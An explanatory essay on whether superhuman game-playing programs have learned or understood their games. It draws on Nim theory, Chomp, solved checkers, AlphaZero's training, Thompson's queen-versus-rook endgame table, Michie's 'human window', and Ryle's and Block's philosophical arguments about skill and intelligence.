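# Does winning every game show that a player has learned the game? Superhuman play, understanding and the range of possible minds

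## What is a winning strategy, and what would count as learning one?

Researchers have used two-player board games to test machine intelligence since 1950, when Claude Shannon described how a computer might play chess. Programs now beat the best human players at checkers, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and they play a few simpler games without mistakes. People disagree about what this success shows about the programs. A program may win by looking moves up in a table, by examining millions of continuations a second, or by using a neural network trained on its own games, and it isn't obvious that any of these amounts to what a person who has learned the game does.

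The difficulty arises without computers too. Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, has a short winning rule. Someone who memorises it wins against any opponent from every position where a win is possible, but may not know why the rule works. Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, proved the rule correct and mentioned in a footnote that a Mr Paul E. More had shown him an equivalent method in 1899 but "could give no proof of his rule". More clearly knew how to win at Nim, but it is harder to say whether he understood the game.

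### The rule for Nim

Two players take turns. On each turn, a player chooses one heap and removes one or more counters from it. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

The rule depends on the nim-sum, which is the heap sizes added in binary without carrying. In practice that means writing the sizes in binary, one under the other, and putting a 0 below each column that holds an even number of 1s and a 1 below each column that holds an odd number. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

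| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The nim-sum is 010, or 2. The rule on the postcard is to always leave a nim-sum of zero. Only the twos column is odd, and only the heap of 3 has a 1 in that column. Its 011 must become 001, which means taking two counters and leaving one. The heaps are then 1, 4 and 5, and every column is even. Making the columns even by changing a different heap would mean raising the 4 to 6 or the 5 to 7, and players may not add counters, so only one of the twelve legal moves wins.

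Suppose the opponent replies by taking two from the heap of 5. That leaves 1, 4 and 3, with a nim-sum of 6, and the winning move is to cut the 4 down to 2, leaving 1, 2 and 3. Whatever the opponent does next, the player can leave two equal heaps and then win by copying each of the opponent's moves on the other heap.

This always works because an opponent who faces a nim-sum of zero cannot leave zero, and the player can then restore it. When the nim-sum is zero, any move changes one heap, so it changes at least one binary digit and leaves some column odd. When the nim-sum is not zero, the player can pick a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column, change that 1 to a 0, and set the digits to its right so that every column is even. The move is legal because the lost digit is worth more than all the digits to its right put together, so the heap gets smaller. The empty table has nim-sum zero and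 the counters must run out, so the player who keeps leaving zero eventually leaves the empty table.

Ferguson's lecture notes, *Game Theory*, place this proof within a general method that works backwards from the end of a game. The method first labels the final position as lost for the player who has to move. It then labels a position as won if some move from it reaches a lost position, and as lost if every move from it reaches a won position, repeating this step until no new labels appear. For Nim, the nim-sum gives the same labels without working backwards.

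Lost positions are rare. Three heaps of between 1 and 15 counters can be combined in 680 ways, and Bouton lists the 35 combinations whose nim-sum is zero. Queen Mary University of London's web demonstration *NIM* points out that boards that look quite different can be of the same strategic type. For example, 1, 14, 15 and 5, 8, 13 are both on Bouton's list. A person could memorize the list, along with the positions where only two equal heaps remain, and win exactly as often as someone who calculates the nim-sum.

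### Knowing that there is a strategy, and having one

Lecture notes from Rutgers (2017) define a winning strategy as a function that assigns an available move to each position, such that a player who always makes the assigned move wins. A function in this mathematical sense only pairs positions with moves, however a player works out the move. The person who adds in binary and the person who has memorised Bouton's list may therefore be following the same strategy.

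The rule on the postcard doesn't always determine a single move. With heaps of 13, 12 and 8, a player can win by cutting the 13 to 4, the 12 to 5, or the 8 to 1. To turn the rule into a single function, we have to add a tie-break, such as "use the leftmost heap that works", and an arbitrary move for the positions in which every move loses.

It is also possible to prove that a winning strategy exists without having one. The standard example is Chomp, played on a rectangular chocolate bar with a poisoned square in the bottom left corner. Players take turns picking a square and eating it together with everything above it and to its right, and whoever eats the poison loses. The first player can force a win on any bar larger than a single square. To see why, suppose the first player eats just the top right square. Either this wins, or the second player has a winning reply. Any reply would also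 have removed the top right square if it were still there, so the first player could have reached the same board by opening with that move. Either way, the first player has a winning opening move.

This is a strategy-stealing argument, and as Ferguson remarks, it gives no hint of what the winning move is. On a square bar the move is easy to find. The first player eats everything except the left column and the bottom row, then mirrors the opponent's moves from one arm of the L to the other. For most oblong bars, finding a winning move is much harder. In *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, Bodwin and Grossman (2019) asked whether this gap between proving that a winning move exists and finding one is an accident of these proofs. They showed that in a general class of games that includes Chomp, finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a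 computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. The result covers the class as a whole, so Chomp itself could be easier. Still, it shows that finding a winning move can be very hard even when it is easy to prove that the first player can win.

Researchers who try to solve games by computer grade their results along these lines. Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, in *Solving Checkers*, take over three degrees from the computer scientist Victor Allis:

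- A game is ultra-weakly solved when the result of best play is known but perhaps no way to achieve it. Chomp on large oblong bars is in this state.
- It is weakly solved when there is also a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position.
- It is strongly solved when there is such a strategy for every legal position. Nim qualifies, thanks to the nim-sum.

The last two require that the computing resources be reasonable. Without that condition, chess would already count as solved, because labelling positions backwards from the end of the game would solve it given enough time.

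A weak solution, unlike a strong one, need not cover positions that the player's own earlier moves have ruled out, so it may not give a move if the game starts from one of them. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, apply the same distinction to players. Their "champion" gets optimal results from the starting position, perhaps by steering every game into familiar positions, while their "expert" finds the best move in any legal position.

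### Superhuman play and perfect play

Superhuman play means getting better results than the best human players. Perfect play means choosing, in every legal position, a move that keeps the best result obtainable from there. Neither implies the other. Many children play tic-tac-toe perfectly without being superhuman at it, and a program can outplay every living player while making mistakes that no human opponent can exploit.

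In checkers, a program surpassed every human player years before anyone announced a strategy proven never to lose. The program, Chinook, narrowly lost a world championship match in 1992 to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Their 1994 rematch stopped when Tinsley fell ill. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player, but it was still not known to be perfect. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) announced a computer proof that best play by both sides leads to a draw, together with a strategy that never loses from the starting position with either colour.

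Even this is a weak solution. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and the proof needed only a small part of them. If the opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof may not show how to win, because it only had to establish a draw. The team judged a strong solution impractical because a table of all positions might take 10¹⁸ bytes even after excellent compression. Chess, for which *Checkers Is Solved* gives between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, has no solution of any degree.

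It is well established that programs play chess and Go at a superhuman level, but not that they play perfectly. One match shows that the program AlphaZero did not play Go perfectly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports 100 games of Go between AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that was itself superhuman. AlphaZero won 60 and lost 40. There were no draws, and in a finite game without draws, one colour must have a winning strategy from the start. AlphaZero lost 19 games with White and 21 with Black, so whichever colour has that strategy, AlphaZero lost at least 19 games that a perfect player would have won.

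### How an AlphaZero-style program works

AlphaZero, a frequent example in debates about machine play, starts with the rules of the game and no human games or advice. It consists mainly of a neural network, a tree search and a training loop.

The network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy output, or policy network, gives a probability for each legal move, as a rough guess at which moves are worth considering. The value output, or value network, estimates how the game will end as a single number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

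The tree search uses these guesses to look ahead. From the current position it runs a set number of simulations, each of which follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The value network rates that position, and the search averages the rating into the record of every move along the line. To decide which move to follow at each step, the program picks the one with the highest total of two terms. One is Q, the average rating that the move has earned so far. The other is an exploration bonus, which in the form that Zhou and Riis give is

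$$U = c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N}$$

where P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_all is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets the appetite for exploring. Take c = 1 and 16 tries in all. A favoured move with P = 0.6 that has had 15 of them gets a bonus of 0.15. A neglected move with P = 0.1 and a single try gets 0.2. If their average ratings are about equal, the neglected move goes next. So the policy network directs the search at the outset, and good or bad results can gradually overrule it. When the simulations are finished, the program normally plays the move that it has tried most often.

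In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the conventional program it faced, examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero made up the difference by using its network to focus the search on the most promising lines.

Training is by self-play. The network's parameters start out random, so the first games are close to random as well. AlphaZero plays both sides, using the search to choose moves, and each finished game supplies a result z of −1, 0 or +1. The training process then adjusts the parameters to reduce

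$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term moves the value estimate v towards the actual result. The second moves the policy probabilities **p** towards **π**, the share of simulations that the search gave to each move. The third keeps the parameters θ small. (This c is a different constant from the one above.) Much of the improvement in play comes from the second term. Search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network learns to predict, without searching, the moves that the search needed many simulations to find. The next search then starts from better predictions and looks further ahead. This loop can fail if the network cannot learn the pattern that separates good moves from bad, because the search then gets poor guidance and the next round of training has little to build on.

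With this method AlphaZero beat Stockfish by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws, and beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a player can be both general and strong. But only the method was general, since Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go.

Researchers usually report the strength of such programs as an Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score for A is

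$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 400 points means about 91 per cent of the available points. After each game A's rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual score and the expected one. A rating is therefore a summary of results against a particular pool of opponents. When the pool consists of earlier versions of the same program, as it did when Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style player on Nim, the number cannot be compared with ratings from elsewhere. Nor does it measure how well the player judges positions that its games seldom reach, and their program did gain rating on a seven-heap board while its network judged positions there little better than chance.

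### Playing well, learning, knowing how and understanding

"Has it learned the game?" runs together several questions that can have different answers.

Match records or a proof can show whether a player plays well, but whether it learned to do so depends on how it acquired its skill. Either can be true without the other. The version of Chinook that solved checkers played without error, but Epstein (2022) writes in *Playing for More than the Win* that it involved no learning. It stored a proof and an endgame database and drew its moves from them. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program did learn, by adjusting its own weights after games against people and against itself, but in Epstein's account it never got beyond a presentable amateur level.

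A strategy cannot learn, because it is a fixed function from positions to moves. A player that changes with experience can learn, and so can a training process that turns one player into a better one. AlphaZero's training changes its parameters θ. These stay fixed once training stops, so the finished program no longer learns from the games it plays, although it got its skill by learning.

How much this concedes depends on how we define learning. Epstein defines it as acquiring and applying knowledge, and says knowledge explains how the data came about. By that definition, a program that had learned Go would understand a good deal about it. A less demanding definition is lasting improvement through experience. It is more useful for separating learning from understanding, because it fits Samuel's program and AlphaZero without assuming an answer to whether they understand the games they play.

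Knowing how to play seems to require more than good results but less than an explanation. In this sense, More knew how to play Nim, but it is less clear whether Chinook knew how to play checkers. Epstein grants that the program "knew everything necessary to play checkers perfectly", and its makers write that deep search "implicitly uncovers knowledge". A sceptic could answer that the knowledge was in the proof and the program only read it out. The answer depends largely on which positions count. A player who is flawless from the starting position but doesn't know what to do in other positions knows how to win the game as people normally play it, but perhaps not how to play it in general.

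Understanding concerns why the moves work. Epstein notes that Chinook could give no reason for rejecting a move except that a better one existed. But asking for reasons is an awkward test for players that have no language, and changing the rules may be a fairer one. In the version of Nim that More described to Bouton, whoever takes the last counter loses. Someone who still follows the postcard is certain to lose from every position where it used to guarantee a win, because it guarantees that they will take the last counter. To correct the strategy, they only have to play as before until the move would leave only heaps of one, and then leave an odd number of them instead of an even number. A person who has followed the proof has a fair chance of working that out during a game.

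Understanding does not guarantee good play either. Someone who has followed the strategy-stealing argument knows why the first player should win at Chomp, but may still have no idea which square to eat on a large oblong bar.

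## Does a table of perfect moves know the game?

The reverse of the Chomp case happened in the 1970s, when a program played one chess ending without mistakes although nobody, including its author, could explain the ideas behind its moves. The ending has only a king and queen against a king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from nearly every position, usually by attacking the king and rook with the same move (a fork), taking the rook and then giving checkmate. Chess players have known this since the eighteenth century, and masters in the 1970s expected to win the ending against anyone. Then Ken Thompson, the co-creator of Unix, computed a table of the whole ending at Bell Laboratories.

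### Working backwards from checkmate

Thompson used retrograde analysis, a chess version of the backward labelling that solves games like Nim. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, recalls Thompson explaining it in a parked car in New Jersey:

1. List every legal arrangement of the four pieces.
2. Write 0 beside every position in which the rook's side is in checkmate.
3. Take back one move by the queen's side from each of these, in every legal way. Write 1 beside the positions this produces, because the queen's side can mate from them in one move.
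4. Take back one move by the rook's side from each position marked 1. If every legal move from the resulting position leads to a marked position, write 2 beside it, because the rook's side cannot escape.
5. Carry on, alternating between the two sides, until a round marks nothing new.

A position where the rook is already gone shows how the numbers build up. White has a king on d5 and a queen on h7, Black has only a king on c8, and White is to move. If White plays the king to c6, Black can only go to b8 or d8, and the queen then mates on b7 or d7. The two mates have the number 0, and the positions just before them have 1. The position after White's king move has 2, since both of Black's replies lose, and the position before that move has 3.

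Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, a doctoral thesis from Edinburgh, puts the procedure in symbols. Let White have the queen, let S(v) be the set of positions one move away from v, and let I₀ be the finished positions. Then

$$I_{2i+1} = \{v : S(v) \cap I_{2i} \neq \varnothing\} \setminus \bigcup_{j \le 2i} I_j$$

$$I_{2i+2} = \{v : S(v) \cap I_{2i+1} \neq \varnothing,\; S(v) \subseteq \bigcup_{j \le 2i+1} I_j\} \setminus \bigcup_{j \le 2i+1} I_j$$

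The first line covers positions with White to move, where one winning move is enough, and the second covers positions with Black to move, where every move must lose. Positions can repeat in chess, unlike in Nim, so some never get a number, and White cannot force a win from those.

The job took half a day on a Bell Labs mainframe. More than 1.7 million of the 1.9 million positions received a number, and the highest was 61 half-moves, or 31 moves by White. This is the longest White can need to give mate or win the rook, whichever comes first. Friedel describes it as the distance to checkmate, but mate can take 35 moves, so Thompson's finished positions probably included those in which White had just captured the rook.

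Other accounts put the table at about four million entries, and the two figures are probably compatible. Four pieces can be placed on 64 squares in 64⁴ ways, or about 16.8 million. Treating rotations and reflections of the board as the same position divides this by roughly eight, to 2.1 million. Counting each arrangement twice, once for each side to move, gives 4.2 million, including illegal positions.

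To play from such a table, a program looks up each position it could move to. With the queen it picks the lowest number and with the rook the highest. The numbers matter for the rook's side because every legal move in a lost position still loses, so any move counts as perfect play. A program whose table recorded only wins, draws and losses could give the rook away at once and still play perfectly. Thompson's program was hard to beat because it also chose the slowest loss. It had no such guidance in drawn positions, where a person would keep the queen and hope for a mistake. Thompson told Friedel that the program would sometimes throw away its extra material there, since the result stayed the same.

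A table can also be wrong because of a mistake in the program that built it. Niblett reports that the only practical way to check a table is for several people to build it independently, as three did for rook against knight. Another early table, for rook and pawn against rook, was flawed because its makers had overlooked that White sometimes has to promote the pawn to a knight.

### Strong players against the table

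In August 1977 two International Masters, the former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day, tried to beat Thompson's defence at a computer chess meeting in Toronto. They had the queen, but after many attempts they still had not won. Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher in Edinburgh, wrote an account that year, which van Emden and Vellino quote at length in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. Niblett dates the event to 1978, but Sports Illustrated covered the Toronto championship in *Let's go, big beige machine!* in its issue of 22 August 1977, which supports Michie's date.

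Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, played two games against the table in 1978. The first began from one of the two positions that need the full 31 moves. Either player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne could afford to waste 19. According to DavidMMIX, in *Browne v Belle*, an annotated record of the games, play stopped after 45 moves and Browne conceded the draw. Friedel says that Browne failed to win in 50, which fits if Browne could see at move 45 that there was not enough time left. Browne then studied the ending, played again later that month from a different position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. (Friedel's recollection that Thompson built the table in the early 1980s must be a few years out.)

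The masters had trouble partly because the program broke a rule they trusted. Textbooks advise the defender to keep the rook next to the king, since a lone rook is easy to lose to a fork or a pin. Michie (1985) reports that the program repeatedly separated them, each time having found a narrow line of play that delayed the loss. Niblett's explanation is that masters play by making plans, and choose ones that avoid positions too complicated to analyse. Chess theory had developed around those plans, so it offered little help once the program departed from them. Niblett found that even in simple endings, human play is almost never the quickest and is often wrong.

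People can still learn this ending. Browne improved within weeks. Friedel also tells of a fourteen-year-old house guest, the future grandmaster Peter Leko, who failed against the computer one evening. At breakfast Leko said he had worked out the method in bed in the dark, and he then won with flawless play. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov also failed when Friedel sat them down together in front of the program, but they were making a hurried attempt in a press room. I expect either would have managed it with a day's work.

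### "It's in the table"

Berliner and Day wanted to ask the program what ideas lay behind its defence. Michie recalls that the answer was always "It's in the table." He granted that the program's knowledge was comprehensive, but nothing in it corresponded to the goals, risks and themes that chess masters think with. It could not have replied, for example, that White must first drive the enemy king to the edge of the board. Michie called the missing part a conceptual interface.

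As with Chinook, a failure to give reasons would by itself be weak evidence that Thompson's table doesn't know the game. The case against the table is stronger because we know exactly what it contains. It has a number for each position, and the entries are related only through the rules of chess.

How much this counts against the table depends on whether we are asking about knowing how to play, learning or understanding. The program finds a best move in every legal position, so it is an expert at this ending in Zhou and Riis's sense. If knowing how to play requires only that, the program knows how to play. It did not learn to play, because the table came from a calculation rather than experience of play. As for understanding, suppose the board were nine by nine. The queen would still generally win, and someone who wins by driving the king to the edge would have somewhere to start. The table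 has no entries for the larger board. Someone could run the calculation again, but that would show that Thompson's method can be adapted to the new board, not that the table can.

Van Emden and Vellino go further than Michie and hold that looking up a move involves no thought at all. They compare the table with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following instructions without understanding the language, and with a similar conversation machine imagined by Ned Block. Thompson's table has the advantage of being real, and other programs can play the same ending by quite different methods.

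### Four programs for one ending

Van Emden and Vellino describe four programs. The full table and the full search are the extremes, and the other two divide the positions into classes.

| Program | What it stores | What it calculates | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | A move for every position | Nothing beyond the look-up | No | Yes |
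| Full search | The rules of chess | Every line of play to the end | Yes | No |
| Move rules | Classes of position, each with a move | Which class the position belongs to | If people can recognise the classes | Yes |
| Subgoal rules | Classes of position, each with a subgoal | The class, then a short search for the subgoal | Yes | Yes |

A programmer can derive move rules from the table by collecting all the positions that share a best move and using machine learning to find features that distinguish them from other positions. A short test for those features then replaces thousands of entries.

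Subgoal rules start from a chess player's advice. The player might divide the ending into stages, such as bringing up the king, driving the enemy king to the edge, and reaching a known position in which the rook has to leave its king's side and is lost to a fork. The program works out which stage it is in and searches only to the end of that stage, which greatly reduces the calculation. *Notes on Queen and King vs. Rook and King* (1980), a memo in the files of the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy, contains a guess that White has about ten plausible moves in a typical position and Black about five. Each pair of moves then multiplies the number of lines by 50, so searching a thirty-move win in full involves 50³⁰ lines, or about 10⁵¹. Dividing the win into ten stages of three moves each reduces the total to 10 × 50³, or 1.25 million.

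All four can play perfectly in the sense that they never turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They may still choose different moves, because a program that works through subgoals may take longer to win than one that follows the table. Niblett calls a strategy correct if it never gives up the result, and optimal if it is also the quickest.

The last two columns of the table describe what Michie called the human window, the range of programs that a person can both understand and carry out. Thompson's table and the full search fall outside it at opposite ends. A person could look up moves in a printed copy of Thompson's table, but would have no idea what the moves were for. The full search is easy to understand, since it consists of the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one side is bad for the other, but nobody could carry it out in their head. *Experiments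 on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (Michie, 1982) adds intelligibility to the user as an aim for machine learning, alongside making stored information more accurate, more plentiful or more efficient to use.

In the 1970s the Hoogovens steel company put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its human operators on as supervisors. The operators could not understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to interfere when it was working well, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to step in when they were needed. Because of problems like this, Michie proposed using chess endings to learn how to build programs that people could supervise.

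### Do limited resources lead to concepts?

Van Emden and Vellino also compare programs by how much memory and processor time they use. They plot every program for the ending on a chart, with memory on one axis and time on the other, and discard any program that uses more of both than another does. The remaining programs form a curve from the full search to the full table. They argue that on logarithmic scales this curve bends towards the origin, because both extremes are wasteful. If the full search remembers some positions it has already worked out, a little memory saves a lot of calculation, but each further addition saves less. Compressing the full table has similarly diminishing returns.

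Computers of a given price form a curve too, since the same money can buy a faster processor or more memory, and this curve bends away from the origin. The cheapest computer that can play the ending is the one whose curve just touches the curve of programs. The curves should touch somewhere in the middle, where the move rules and subgoal rules are. So using concepts saves money, and van Emden and Vellino suggest that intelligence may necessarily arise when a system with limited resources faces a complex enough task.

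The argument gives a good reason to expect designs between the extremes, but a much weaker reason to expect those designs to contain concepts. The memo from McCarthy's files describes one that doesn't. A full table of two million six-bit entries would fill about 350,000 of the computer's 36-bit words, more than the 256K that a program could conveniently use. The memo suggests storing only the positions whose distance from the win is, for example, a multiple of four. From any other position, the program searches ahead until it reaches a stored one. According to the memo, somewhat more economical indexing should let the main table fit into 128K words. This was a proposal, not a finished program, but it trades memory for calculation just as van Emden and Vellino require, and it contains nothing about edges, forks or plans.

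A program built from rules can also be hard to understand. Ivan Bratko wrote an advice program for the weaker side in rook against knight, found errors in its play, and wrote a second version, which Niblett showed was also incorrect. Niblett concluded that attempts to get this ending completely right lead to a system that is hard to modify and "conceptually opaque". Niblett had more success with a simpler ending, king and pawn against king, producing a strategy with a proof of correctness. But Haworth and Velliste, in a 1998 paper that accompanies Haworth (2019), in *Chess endgame news*, observe that even in this ending programmers kept adding rules and finding positions the rules didn't handle. With Black to move, the advice to run the pawn up the board is enough for about three-quarters of White's wins, but the rest are harder to capture in rules.

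That suggests human concepts are so compact partly because people tolerate exceptions. The rule "Keep the rook next to the king" is short and useful but sometimes wrong. Van Emden and Vellino compare programs that never go wrong, so their argument doesn't cover human players, who accept some errors in exchange for shorter rules.

They also concede that for queen against rook the argument needs an idealised market, because even the cheapest real computer can hold the whole table. Tables for all four-piece endings now take up less than 30 megabytes in total. They therefore turn to the full game, where real storage limits apply.

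On their assumptions, a full table for chess would have 10⁵⁰ entries of 10 bytes each, or 10⁵¹ bytes in total. That is 10⁴² gigabytes, not the 10³⁹ they give, which would be right in terabytes. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion. Even with only 10⁴⁰ positions, the lowest estimate in *Checkers Is Solved*, the table would need 10³² gigabytes, while the largest set of chess tables so far takes up 140,000 gigabytes. Thompson told Friedel that storing the full table would mean dismantling a planetary system.

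A full search of chess is just as infeasible, so every program that plays the whole game well has to be somewhere between a complete table and a full search. Van Emden and Vellino's example is Deep Fritz, which played at grandmaster level on ordinary computers. They say that it could show a grandmaster a better move but could not give reasons that might persuade the grandmaster to play it. Deep Fritz was still outside the human window, even though it used neither extreme.

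### Wins that take more than five hundred moves

Since Thompson's table, programmers have extended retrograde analysis to every ending with up to seven pieces, about 424 trillion positions. The longest forced win among them takes 549 moves to reach checkmate. Nobody has completed the tables for eight pieces, but in 2021 Marc Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position in which the winning side needs 584 moves to reach mate, a winning capture or a promotion. The longest known seven-piece win by that measure takes 517 moves. The eight-piece search was limited, so longer wins may exist. Wins like these would often count as draws in a tournament under the fifty-move rule, which the tables that contain them usually ignore.

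Strong players find such play hard to understand. After going through six-piece wins of more than 200 moves, the chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. Friedel calls the play of the larger tables "completely incomprehensible". John Nunn, a grandmaster who wrote three books based on Thompson's tables, was more hopeful in 1995 and expected people to keep finding explanations of endings that are easier to follow. But he was writing about endings with at most five pieces, so these opinions may not conflict.

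Michie thought the first thing to find out about any task was whether it had a human window. The longest seven-piece wins may not have one. There may be no stages or subgoals that a person could learn, and the shortest correct account of the winning moves may be nearly as long as the table. Nobody has proved this, and the fact that masters don't understand these wins is poor evidence for it. Berliner and Day could not understand the rook's defence in 1977, but Leko later worked out overnight how to beat it.

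## Does it matter how the winning moves are produced?

After his night's work, Peter Leko could win with a queen against a rook, and so could a program that used Thompson's table, but they found their moves in completely different ways. Some philosophers think this difference doesn't affect whether each of them knows how to play the ending, because knowing how to do something is being able to do it. Others think the way a player produces the moves can settle the question, or that the answer depends on whether the player cares about the game.

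### Skill and luck

In the second chapter of *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known defence of the idea that knowing how consists in what someone can do. He argued against the belief that an action is intelligent only if the person first consults a rule in their head. He pointed out that people can consult rules well or badly. If doing something well always required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule well would require consulting another, and so on, and nobody could ever start.

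In one of Ryle's examples, a boy learning chess knows how to play if he normally makes legal moves, avoids illegal ones and protests when his opponent makes one, even if he can't recite the rules. Reciting them isn't enough if he can't make the moves. Ryle called this kind of knowledge a disposition, like brittleness. To call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not to name a hidden cause. Skills are more complicated than brittleness because they show in many kinds of action. They also differ from habits because a skilled person adapts to circumstances and keeps learning rather than repeating the same performance.

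Ryle also imagined a drunk man at a chessboard who happens to make the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. Spectators will attribute it to luck if most of his other moves are illegal or pointless, and if he wouldn't play the move again in the same situation, wouldn't applaud it from someone else and couldn't describe the threat it met. They can find all this out without knowing what went on in his head. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block quotes Ryle as saying that such inquiries concern "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", not causes, but Block thought Ryle was wrong about this.

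A series of good results can mislead, just as a single move can. Block describes a man called Jones who plays two of the world's leading grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. Jones plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and keeps copying moves until the games end. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that this had really happened.) The two games contain the same moves, so Jones either wins one and loses the other or draws both, and always scores one point out of two. If both grandmasters are rated 2700, a player rated 2700 would expect the same score, even though Jones may not know basic tactics such as the fork. But he can't score more than half the points, so his trick could not produce superhuman results.

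Ryle can easily answer the Jones example by pointing out that the method stops working if one grandmaster goes home or if Jones has to play White on both boards. Jones's good moves depended on special circumstances, as the drunk man's depended on luck. The trick shows that results can mislead, but it doesn't settle whether skill consists in dispositions. A counterexample to that view would have to be a player who would respond well in every circumstance and still lack the ability, and Block set out to describe one.

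### A machine that looks up its replies

Block wrote about conversation and started from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Some people define intelligence as passing this test. Block first improves the definition, so that his argument doesn't succeed only because the definition was badly stated. Judges may be gullible or prejudiced, so he drops the judge and supposes that someone has defined a "sensible" reply without circularity. An intelligent person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid has no disposition to reply sensibly, so he refers to a capacity instead. On the improved definition, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others.

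His argument against this view can be set out in five steps:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. There is a finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour. A very large team could in principle list all those in which one side's remarks are sensible throughout.
3. A simple machine could use the list to converse. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything.
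4. The machine isn't intelligent. Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
5. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block calls this conclusion psychologism. The one-hour limit makes little difference, since the team could prepare for a conversation of any length in the same way, and human conversations also have to end.

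The argument depends mostly on step 4. Block supports it by asking who deserves credit for the machine's replies. If the machine types a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. If its makers had instead equipped it to learn and solve problems, its puns would be its own. In a footnote, however, Block says the real defect is that the machine's processing is so elementary, not that it borrows from its programmers. The same machine would be just as unintelligent if it came into existence by a cosmic accident.

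Block accepts that a mind can work differently from ours and still be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave just as people do, and with whom we trade and exchange films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently, as if a designer had made different engineering choices. One species might reason directly in the sentences of its own language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians weren't intelligent after all. His argument excludes only one way of producing replies, so it doesn't require minds to work like ours. He admits that he can't say much about what the machine lacks, beyond a certain richness of processing that may have to do with applying general principles.

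An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, including cases that the laws of physics rule out. At a conference in 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested, as a repair, counting a system as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without an exponential explosion in the amount of searching. Block replied that this is a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has already accepted psychologism. The condition might also exclude people, because the human brain may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful.

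Block's answer works if the question is what intelligence is, but the objection is more useful for judging a player we have actually met. Nobody could store a complete list of conversations, so an hour of good conversation is evidence that the speaker isn't using one. The same goes for a program that plays the whole of chess well. The program might still do nothing rich enough to satisfy Block, who suggests that a small list and a bag of tricks might be enough to match most people in conversation.

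Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but disagrees about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that its linguistic behaviour shows that it isn't intelligent, and that its inner processes are irrelevant. If so, Block's example supports a form of behaviourism. Ben-Yami cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. But Block can always enlarge the list in response to this kind of argument. If a critic objects that the machine can't comment on what is in the room, Block gives it cameras and a robot body, and has the programmers prepare a response to every possible sequence of inputs. It is hard to see what behaviour could still be missing. Ben-Yami's argument works better against tables that people have actually built, because they are all limited.

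### From conversation to games

Block's machine is easier to describe for a game than for conversation, and for a few games it can be built. Block had to suppose that someone could define a sensible reply, but the rules of chess determine which moves keep the best obtainable result. His machine also needs the whole conversation so far, since a good reply may depend on something said half an hour ago. In chess, the best move depends almost entirely on the present position. (The exceptions involve castling, capturing en passant and the rules about draws.) So a complete table for chess would need at most about 10⁵⁰ entries instead of 10¹⁵⁰⁰, and the table for the queen against rook endgame already exists.

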